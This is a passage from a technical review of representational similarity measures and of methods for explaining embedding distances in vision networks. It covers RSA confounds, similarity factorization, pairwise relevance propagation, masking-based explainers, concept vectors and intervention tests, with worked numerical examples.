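Both systems separate the clusters in the first dataset, so their distances correlate strongly. In the second dataset, the first system places the clusters as far apart as before, but the other places them in the same direction, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed. A high correlation on one dataset may therefore mean only that the features the two systems use always vary together in its photographs.

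The remedy is to use pictures that separate objects from their usual backgrounds, such as cows on beaches and cars on lawns. Dujmović and colleagues recommend a wider variety of datasets and controlled changes to the pictures. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a shorter version of their work, treats such changes as necessary for RSA to remain a tool for comparing networks with people.

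Some philosophers and psychologists would reply that a representation consists only of the relations among its states, so two systems with the same distances represent the world in the same way by definition. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help us find out whether a network recognises cows by their shape or by the grass, because a network that uses shape and one that uses grass would count as the same if their distances matched. The definition also makes sameness depend on which images are used, since the two systems above would share a representation on one dataset but not on the other.

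### Similar distances from differently organised units

Two networks may also respond to much the same visual properties but divide these responses differently among their units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed this division in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. If a network's responses are arranged in a table with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, RSA and CKA use distances between rows, because they compare pictures. Bertram and colleagues also looked at distances between columns, which show whether the units form separate specialized groups or a continuum.

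The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a second objective that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. The table shows how one set of networks changed as this objective was given more weight. All similarities are measured against the network trained without it. The last column compares how the units are arranged, using a variant of the Wasserstein distance that is based on the best match between the distances among units in one network and those in the other.

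| Weight of the second objective | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | Similarity of unit arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.466 |
| 50 | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.284 |

RSA and CKA also fall, but far more slowly than the values in the last column. In a larger comparison with 20 training runs per condition, giving the second objective a weight of 10 did not significantly change either measure. RSA averaged 0.958 without the second objective and 0.961 with it, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases.

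In the same comparison, a measure of attribution overlap between classes fell from 0.463 to 0.407 in the final layer, which Bertram and colleagues interpret as a sign of more class-specific circuits. So the distances between pictures of digits stayed almost the same while the sharing of units between digits changed. The change is statistically clear but modest, about 12%, and in the layer before it the overlap hardly moved (0.902 against 0.889, not significant). The article's phrase "fundamentally different internal architectures" seems too strong, since both networks may well respond to the same pen strokes. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the arrangement, because the second objective also sharpened the units' responses and altered their connections.

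They also found that a small part of a network can closely reproduce the distances of the whole. From 2,000 sampled units of a vision transformer, they chose one subset of about 100 units spread across the whole range of response patterns and another bunched into ten groups. Their RSA scores with the full set were 0.94 and 0.98, respectively. Two circuits that run through different units could therefore produce nearly the same geometry.

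### Different distances with the same function

The inference can fail in the other direction too, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, demonstrate. Their simplest network encodes a direction on a circle with four units, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit responds with the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or with zero if the cosine is negative. The whole set of preferred directions can be turned by any angle $\varphi$, and a linear readout can still recover the input perfectly. But the dot product between the embeddings of two inputs at a right angle is

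$$\rho(\varphi) = \sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$$

This is 0 at $\varphi = 0^\circ$ and 0.5 at $\varphi = 45^\circ$, so the distance between the same two inputs shrinks from 1.41 to 1.

This is compatible with the result of Harvey and colleagues, which ties geometry to what one can read out. Take the inputs right, up, left and down, and the target 1, −1, 1, −1, which separates horizontal from vertical. At $\varphi = 0$, each input activates its own unit, so a linear readout can produce any target. At $\varphi = 45^\circ$, each input activates two neighbouring units equally, and the embeddings of right and left add up to the same vector as those of up and down. Any linear readout must then give the two pairs the same total, but the target's totals are 2 and −2, so no linear readout can produce it. The different geometry therefore reflects a difference in what one can read out, but only for a task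 that treats those four directions as special. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth claim equivalence only for tasks that treat all directions alike.

They found the same pattern in 1,000 networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. The more two networks differed in their arbitrary starting angle, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91), but the angle had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the picture (correlation 0.03). The first correlation shows that CKA fell consistently, but it doesn't measure how far CKA fell. In the simple model, the effect shrinks quickly as more units of the same width cover the circle. The researchers also tested three ordinary pretrained image models, but only to show that rotation can affect their similarity scores, and they make no claim about how much this matters in practice.

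### Finding the properties behind a distance matrix

A dog's embedding may be closer to a cow's than to a car's because dogs and cows are both animals, both natural things, or similar in size or shape. The similarity value alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a method for identifying the separate properties underlying a full table of pairwise similarities.

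The method, SRF, starts from a table of similarities $S$ with no negative entries and approximates it by

$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0$$

$W$ has a row for each item and a column for each dimension, so the similarity of two items is the sum of the products of their values on each dimension. If the dog has the values $(2,1)$, the cow $(2,0)$ and the car $(0,1)$, then dog and cow have a similarity of 4, all from the first dimension, while dog and car have a similarity of 1, all from the second. The method chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some entries of the table and checking which number predicts them best.

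The ban on negative values matters because rotating the rows of $W$ leaves $WW^\top$ unchanged, so without some restriction infinitely many solutions would fit equally well. The ban works best when most items have nonzero values on only a few dimensions. Any rotation of a dog at $(2,0)$ and a car at $(0,2)$ gives at least one of them a negative value, though the two dimensions can still be swapped. But a dog at $(2,1)$ and a cow at $(1,2)$ can rotate to $(2.24, 0)$ and $(1.79, 1.34)$ without changing their similarities. In simulations, Mahner and colleagues recovered the true dimensions well when they were sparse and less well when they overlapped heavily.

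On real data, including CLIP embeddings, brain recordings and people's judgements, the method found between 2 and 268 dimensions per dataset. These dimensions were fairly stable across restarts and reproduced the densely sampled tables well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.88. Splitting the table this way can also help test a specific hypothesis, such as "animals are similar to one another". RSA compares the hypothesis with the whole table, which many other properties also shape. SRF compares it with the single dimension that fits it best, and in simulations SRF detected true properties at noise levels where RSA missed them.

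SRF therefore provides more information than a single distance. It returns groups of items that are similar, apparently for one reason, but a person still has to name the reason. If one dimension has high values for dogs, cows and horses, it could stand for fur, four legs or grass. More varied pictures would narrow the choice, but SRF works only from the similarities. The network of Dujmović and colleagues that relied on a pixel had nearly the same distances as the ordinary network, so SRF should find much the same groups in both. A person might label one of those groups "animals" even though the network used only the position of a pixel.

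### Claims that distances support and claims that they don't

Distances between embeddings are good evidence of what a linear readout can extract from a network for the pictures compared. If the embeddings of animals and vehicles form two well-separated groups, a simple classifier can tell them apart, whatever features produced the separation. This is often enough in practice, for example when someone wants to reuse a network's embeddings for a new task.

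They are also evidence about which classes a network may confuse, provided that one takes the spread of each class into account. Suppose the pictures of two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ along the line between their centroids, and the boundary lies halfway. If the centroids are a distance $d$ apart, the share of errors is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

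where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 4$, the network gets 2.3% of pictures wrong if $\sigma = 1$ and 15.9% if $\sigma = 2$. A tree of centroids like the one for the Gorongosa animals leaves out $\sigma$, so it can suggest likely confusions but not how common they are.

Showing which features a model uses requires editing the images and measuring how the distances change. In the fur and grass example, replacing the cow's grass with sand moves the cow from 4 to 0 in the grass network, the same position as the car, but leaves the fur network's distances unchanged. This one edit is enough to distinguish the two networks, which was impossible from the original table. Methods that trace a single distance back to regions of the image can suggest which edit to try first.

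A claim about circuits requires a change to the network itself, as when Żukowska and colleagues suppressed selected connections in CLIP.

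## Explaining a distance directly

Attribution maps for two classes explain each class's score, not the distance between the classes. Another method is to take a picture from each class and compute how much each region or feature of both pictures contributes to their similarity. Averaging these contributions over many such pairs then explains how close the two classes are.

### Splitting a similarity into pairs of regions

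In the pooled design, this split is exact. The first picture's embedding $F$ is the average of its local features $A_p$ over $Z$ cells, and the second picture's embedding $F'$ is the average of $A'_q$ over $Z'$ cells. Their dot product is therefore

$$F\cdot F' = \frac{1}{ZZ'}\sum_{p}\sum_{q} A_p\cdot A'_q$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of cells, one from each picture. Dividing every term by the lengths of the two embeddings splits the cosine similarity in the same way. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) used a one-sided version, which gives each cell of one picture its share of the similarity to the whole other picture. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) kept the sums over the cells of both pictures.

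Suppose the local features have two entries, one for an antelope's body and one for dry grass. In an impala photograph, the left cell contains the animal, $(4,0)$, and the right cell contains grass, $(0,6)$. In a reedbuck photograph, the grass is on the left, $(0,6)$, and the animal is on the right, $(2,0)$. Averaging each photograph's cells gives the embeddings $(2,3)$ and $(1,3)$, which have a dot product of 11 and a cosine of 0.96.

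| | Reedbuck photo, left (grass) | Reedbuck photo, right (animal) |
|---|---|---|
| Impala photo, left (animal) | 0 | 2 |
| Impala photo, right (grass) | 9 | 0 |

Grass accounts for 9 of the 11 units of similarity. The split links the two patches of grass even though they are on opposite sides, so the photographs don't have to be aligned first.

Adding up the rows gives the one-sided map for the impala photograph, 2 for the animal and 9 for the grass. That map is simpler, but it can hide links between parts of the two images. In an example from Zhu and colleagues that compares two faces, the one-sided map for the second face highlighted only the eyes, but the full split also showed a strong link between the two mouths.

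The split extends to classes. If class $a$ has $N_a$ pictures and class $b$ has $N_b$, the average dot product over all pairs equals the dot product of the centroids:

$$\mu_a\cdot\mu_b = \frac{1}{N_aN_b}\sum_{x\in a}\sum_{x'\in b}F(x)\cdot F(x')$$

Averaging the pairwise splits therefore explains why two centroids are close, but not why two class vectors are. Some of the centroids' closeness may be common to all classes, as with class vectors. Subtracting the average embedding of all classes first changes the question to why these two classes are closer than most.

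### Tracing the pairs back to the pictures

A cell's local feature depends on a wide area of the picture and on many earlier layers, so *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extends the split through the whole network. Its method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to trace class scores back to pixels.

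BiLRP traces each entry of the embedding separately. For entry $m$, let $R_{im}$ be the share that comes from region $i$ of the first picture and $R'_{jm}$ the share that comes from region $j$ of the second. The contribution of the pair is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_m R_{im}R'_{jm}$$

In a network without bias terms, the shares of an entry add up to that entry. Summing $R_{ij}$ over all pairs of regions therefore gives the dot product of the two embeddings. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes the result as a set of weighted links between the features of the two images.

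In the earlier example, a deckchair and a horse have the same embedding. BiLRP attributes all of their similarity to a link between the deckchair's stripes and the horse's hooves, which shows that the two images match because of different properties.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, then compared BiLRP's links with the true matches. BiLRP's links were closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods.

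They then applied it to photographs and VGG-16. Two birds matched at the eyes and two aeroplanes at the front, as one might expect. But in one pair, a horse's muzzle matched a sheep's head, and in another, the similarity came from a small white calf at the edge of the picture instead of the two large animals. Similarity between frames of a football video came partly from the player and partly from the corner flag behind him. These cases don't show how common such matches are, because the researchers selected them.

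For pairs of faces, the links at the last feature layer covered little except the eyes or nose, while those at an earlier layer covered much more. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had lost features useful for telling people apart. Results from linear classifiers supported this. On a collection of 605 people, the classifiers were 62% accurate with the earlier layer's features and 19% accurate with the last layer's.

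The main drawback is the amount of computation, because an embedding with $h$ entries requires $2h$ backward passes through the network. The researchers therefore first reduced VGG-16's features to 100 random combinations. The method also needs access to the network's layers and a suitable rule for each kind of layer. Researchers have since applied the method to text encoders, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

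### Distance Explainer

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, avoided the internal layers by hiding parts of a picture and measuring how its distance from a reference changes. The procedure, with their default settings, is:

1. Embed the reference picture once.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the other picture, each with about half of it hidden at random in blocks from an 8 by 8 grid.
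3. Embed each copy and compute its cosine distance from the reference.
4. Rank the copies by distance and keep the masks of the closest 10% and the farthest 10%.
5. For each pixel, count how often it was visible in the closest copies and subtract how often it was visible in the farthest ones.

A region has a positive value if it brings the pictures closer and a negative value if it moves them farther apart. Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for wings and one for stripes. A bee is at $(1,2)$ and a fly is at $(1,0)$. The full bee is at distance 0.55 from the fly. A copy of the bee picture showing only the wings is at distance 0, and one showing only the stripes is at distance 1. The map is +1 at the wings and −1 at the stripes because these are the regions shown in the closest and farthest copies, respectively.

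Meijer and Bos first tried weighting each mask by its distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so all the weights were nearly equal. Ranking the masks by distance solves this problem but discards the size of the effect, so a map can look just as strong when hiding half the picture barely changes the distance as when it changes it a lot.

In real photographs of a bee and a fly, the wings reduced the distance between the images and the stripes increased it. In a comparison of a car with a bicycle, most of the car increased the distance, but the wheels were not among the strongly differing regions. When a CLIP model compared the car with the caption "a bicycle", the explanation map highlighted the wheels if the masks left a tenth of the car or less visible, and the body if they left more visible.

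The comparisons between photographs used an unusual embedding, the 1,000 class probabilities that ResNet-50 produces. If the model assigns nearly all the probability for the fly photograph to "fly", the distance depends mostly on the probability it assigns to "fly" for the masked bee photograph. The map is then close to an ordinary attribution map for "fly" on the bee photograph, and it reveals less about the layer before the output.

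To test whether the map was faithful to the network, Meijer and Bos deleted pixels from the bee photograph in three orders. Deleting the least fly-like regions first brought the bee much closer to the fly in embedding space, as the map implies. Deleting the most fly-like regions first had about as little effect as deleting random pixels, which the researchers attribute to the network's confidence that the picture showed a bee. The test therefore supports the claim that the stripes separate the two pictures, but not that the wings bring them closer.

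In another test, they scrambled the weights of VGG-16 layer by layer, starting from either end. The correlation between the new maps and the original stayed between −0.27 and 0.30, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. Scrambling one layer alone sometimes changed the maps much less, with a correlation as high as 0.92.

### An earlier test with attributes

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) had already evaluated masking methods on 20,000 pairs of fashion pictures and 20,000 pairs of animal pictures in *Why do These Match?*, which they describe as the first quantitative study of explanations for image similarity. They also paired each map with an attribute, such as "striped" or "golden", because highlighting a necklace doesn't show whether its shape or its colour produced the match.

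Each attribute was tested by replacing the picture with others that resembled it in every attribute except that one. On the animal pictures, this lowered the similarity by 24.1% for attributes the method chose and by 8.5% for random ones. But it lowered the similarity by 22.0% for attributes taken from a fixed ranking that was the same for every pair. Most of the effect therefore came from knowing which attributes matter to the network in general.

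The study also tested whether explanations helped people guess which of two pictures the network placed closer to a third. On the fashion pictures, people guessed correctly 66.0% of the time without explanations and 56.7% with maps, although everyone who saw the maps called them helpful. Only 59 people took part across seven versions of the test, so the difference may be due to chance, but those favorable ratings are poor evidence that the maps improved people's guesses.

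### Explaining similarity by concepts

A link between two regions doesn't identify the property they share. In July 2026, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, addressed this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions $v_k$ so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each embedding:

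$$F \approx \sum_k u_k v_k$$

Each direction is a candidate concept, and $u_k$ measures how strongly a picture contains it. A person names the concept by looking at the image crops that activate it most. Stripes appeared to be the concept that contributed most to the similarity between a striped shirt and a striped blouse. Other contributing concepts appeared to be the neckline and the contrast between the garment and its background.

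The researchers measure a concept's importance by subtracting $u_k v_k$ from one picture's embedding and recording how far the similarity falls. They do the same for the other picture and add the two decreases. If the similarity is a dot product and the dictionary reproduces the embeddings exactly, the importances of all the concepts add up to twice the similarity.

They tested this on collages of four small photographs from CIFAR-10, where they knew which photographs two collages shared. Removing a shared concept from one collage lowered the cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs. The table shows the average relative drop alongside the predictions of two simple models. The first assumes that each photograph adds a vector of length one at a right angle to the others. The second also includes a vector common to all collages, with a squared length of 3.

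| Photographs shared | Measured fall | Model without a common vector | Model with a common vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 23.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 14.0% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 20.9% | 100% | 19.0% |

In the last row, removing the only shared photograph leaves 79% of the similarity. A common vector may explain this, because in the second model two collages with no photographs in common would still have a cosine of 0.43. Incomplete removal alone would produce a different pattern. Without a common vector, removing a quarter of each photograph's vector would lower the cosine by about 20% in the last row but by less than 1% in the first. The measured values are averages over several networks, so the good fit doesn't prove that a common vector is the cause, but this explanation is consistent with the large common component found in CLIP's embeddings.

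Removing a concept from the embedding also avoids showing the network strange-looking pictures, such as collages with one quarter blurred or greyed out. In all six networks tested, the edited embeddings were closer to the embeddings of ordinary collages than the embeddings of these altered collages were. This advantage is partly automatic, because a smaller change leaves the embedding closer to where it started.

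A more serious problem is that the edit happens after the network has processed the picture. Subtracting a "stripes" direction shows how much of the similarity lies along that direction, but it can't confirm that stripes in the picture caused it. The concept names can also mislead. In one case, removing the "truck" concept from a collage's embedding made it less similar to that of a collage with a car but no truck. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to shared parts such as wheels and windows, and partly to a dictionary limited to ten concepts.

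### Changing the distance and mapping differences

CSIM, which Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues introduced in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, replaces the ordinary similarity with the cosine between two lists of concept strengths, so a user can switch concepts off. For striped and plain clothes, the average similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.72 without the relevant concepts and fell to 0.40 when only those concepts remained. For V-necks and crew necks, switching off the relevant concepts hardly changed it (0.63 to 0.64). These results show directly how the concepts affect CSIM, but they apply to the original distance only as far as the two measures agree.

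DiffCAM, from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, maps what separates a picture from a group of reference pictures. If $z$ is the picture's pooled embedding, $\mu$ is the group's average and $S$ describes how the group varies, the method weights the feature maps by

$$w = S^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A small difference in a feature that hardly varies within the reference group can therefore outweigh a large difference in a feature that varies a lot. DiffCAM's maps, like the Finer-CAM maps of Zhang and colleagues, do not highlight shared evidence. DiffCAM needs no class scores, so it also works on networks trained without labels. When the reference group was a similar bird species, its maps overlapped more with the parts that distinguish the two species than the maps of three earlier methods did (0.20 against 0.14 to 0.15). When the reference species was chosen at random, one earlier method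 did slightly better.

### Removing a feature from a pair of classes

An intervention tests an explanation by changing the pictures. If impala and reedbuck stay just as close after we replace the dry grass in every impala photograph, the grass probably doesn't account for their closeness, however brightly a map marks it. Running this test for a pair of classes takes five steps:

1. Choose the distance measure and embed many photographs of both classes, along with photographs of a few more distant classes as controls.
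2. Use pairwise maps or concepts to pick a candidate feature, such as dry grass.
3. Replace that feature in the photographs of one class, using varied replacements, and recompute the class centroid.
4. Measure how its distance to the other class and to the control classes changes.
5. Repeat the test with the other class edited instead.

The controls matter because an edit can move a class away from everything. Write $a'$ for the edited class $a$, $b$ for its neighbour and $c$ for a control class. The effect specific to the pair is

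$$E = \big[d(a',b)-d(a,b)\big]-\big[d(a',c)-d(a,c)\big]$$

Suppose an embedding has two entries, the first recording an antelope's body and the second recording dry grass. The reedbuck centroid is at $(4,2)$, and the baboon centroid, which serves as the control, is at $(0,3)$.

| Impala centroid | Distance to reedbuck | Distance to baboon | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $(4,3)$ | 1 | 4 | |
| Without grass, $(4,0)$ | 2 | 5 | 0 |
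| Without the antelope body, $(0,3)$ | 4.1 | 0 | 7.1 |

Removing the grass increases the impala's distance from the reedbuck and the baboon by the same amount. Grass therefore brings these animals closer together in general, while the body explains why the impala is closer to the reedbuck than to the baboon.

Editing both classes at once can give the opposite result. Without grass, impala and reedbuck would both be at $(4,0)$, closer than before, even though the grass had contributed to their similarity. Plummer and colleagues describe the same problem with two garments that match if both have a special button or both lack it. Hiding one button lowers the similarity, but hiding both does not. Plummer and colleagues generally got better maps by changing only one picture.

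### What can go wrong with the test

As in other masking experiments, the network may react to the edit itself, a risk that Meijer and Bos acknowledge for blacked-out regions. Replacing dry grass with sand is more natural than blacking it out, but can still leave seams or change the lighting. Replacing the grass with different dry grass is a useful control. If this moves the centroid as far as sand does, the movement comes from the editing. Photographs of impalas already standing on bare ground would need no editing, but they may also differ in camera or time of day.

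When features are redundant, removing them one at a time can fail to show that the model uses them. Suppose one entry of the embedding is the larger of two signals, one for horns and one for a tan coat, and both signals are 1 in impalas and in reedbuck. Removing either the horns or the coat leaves the entry at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. The test therefore has to include combinations of features before it can rule any of them out, and ten candidate features make 45 pairs.

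Closeness may also depend on many features at once. Stylianou and colleagues found that, for 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same person, the ten embedding entries that mattered most accounted for less than 30% of the similarity on average. Entries aren't the same as visual properties, but if similarity were spread as widely across properties, each one would look unimportant when removed alone.

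Finally, a feature can bring two centroids together without helping the network to recognise either class, because the class vectors may give it no weight. Recording the class scores for the same edited photographs would show whether this happens. If replacing the grass moves the impala centroid away from the reedbuck centroid but leaves the score for "impala" unchanged, the grass explains some of the closeness, but the network doesn't use it to recognise impalas.
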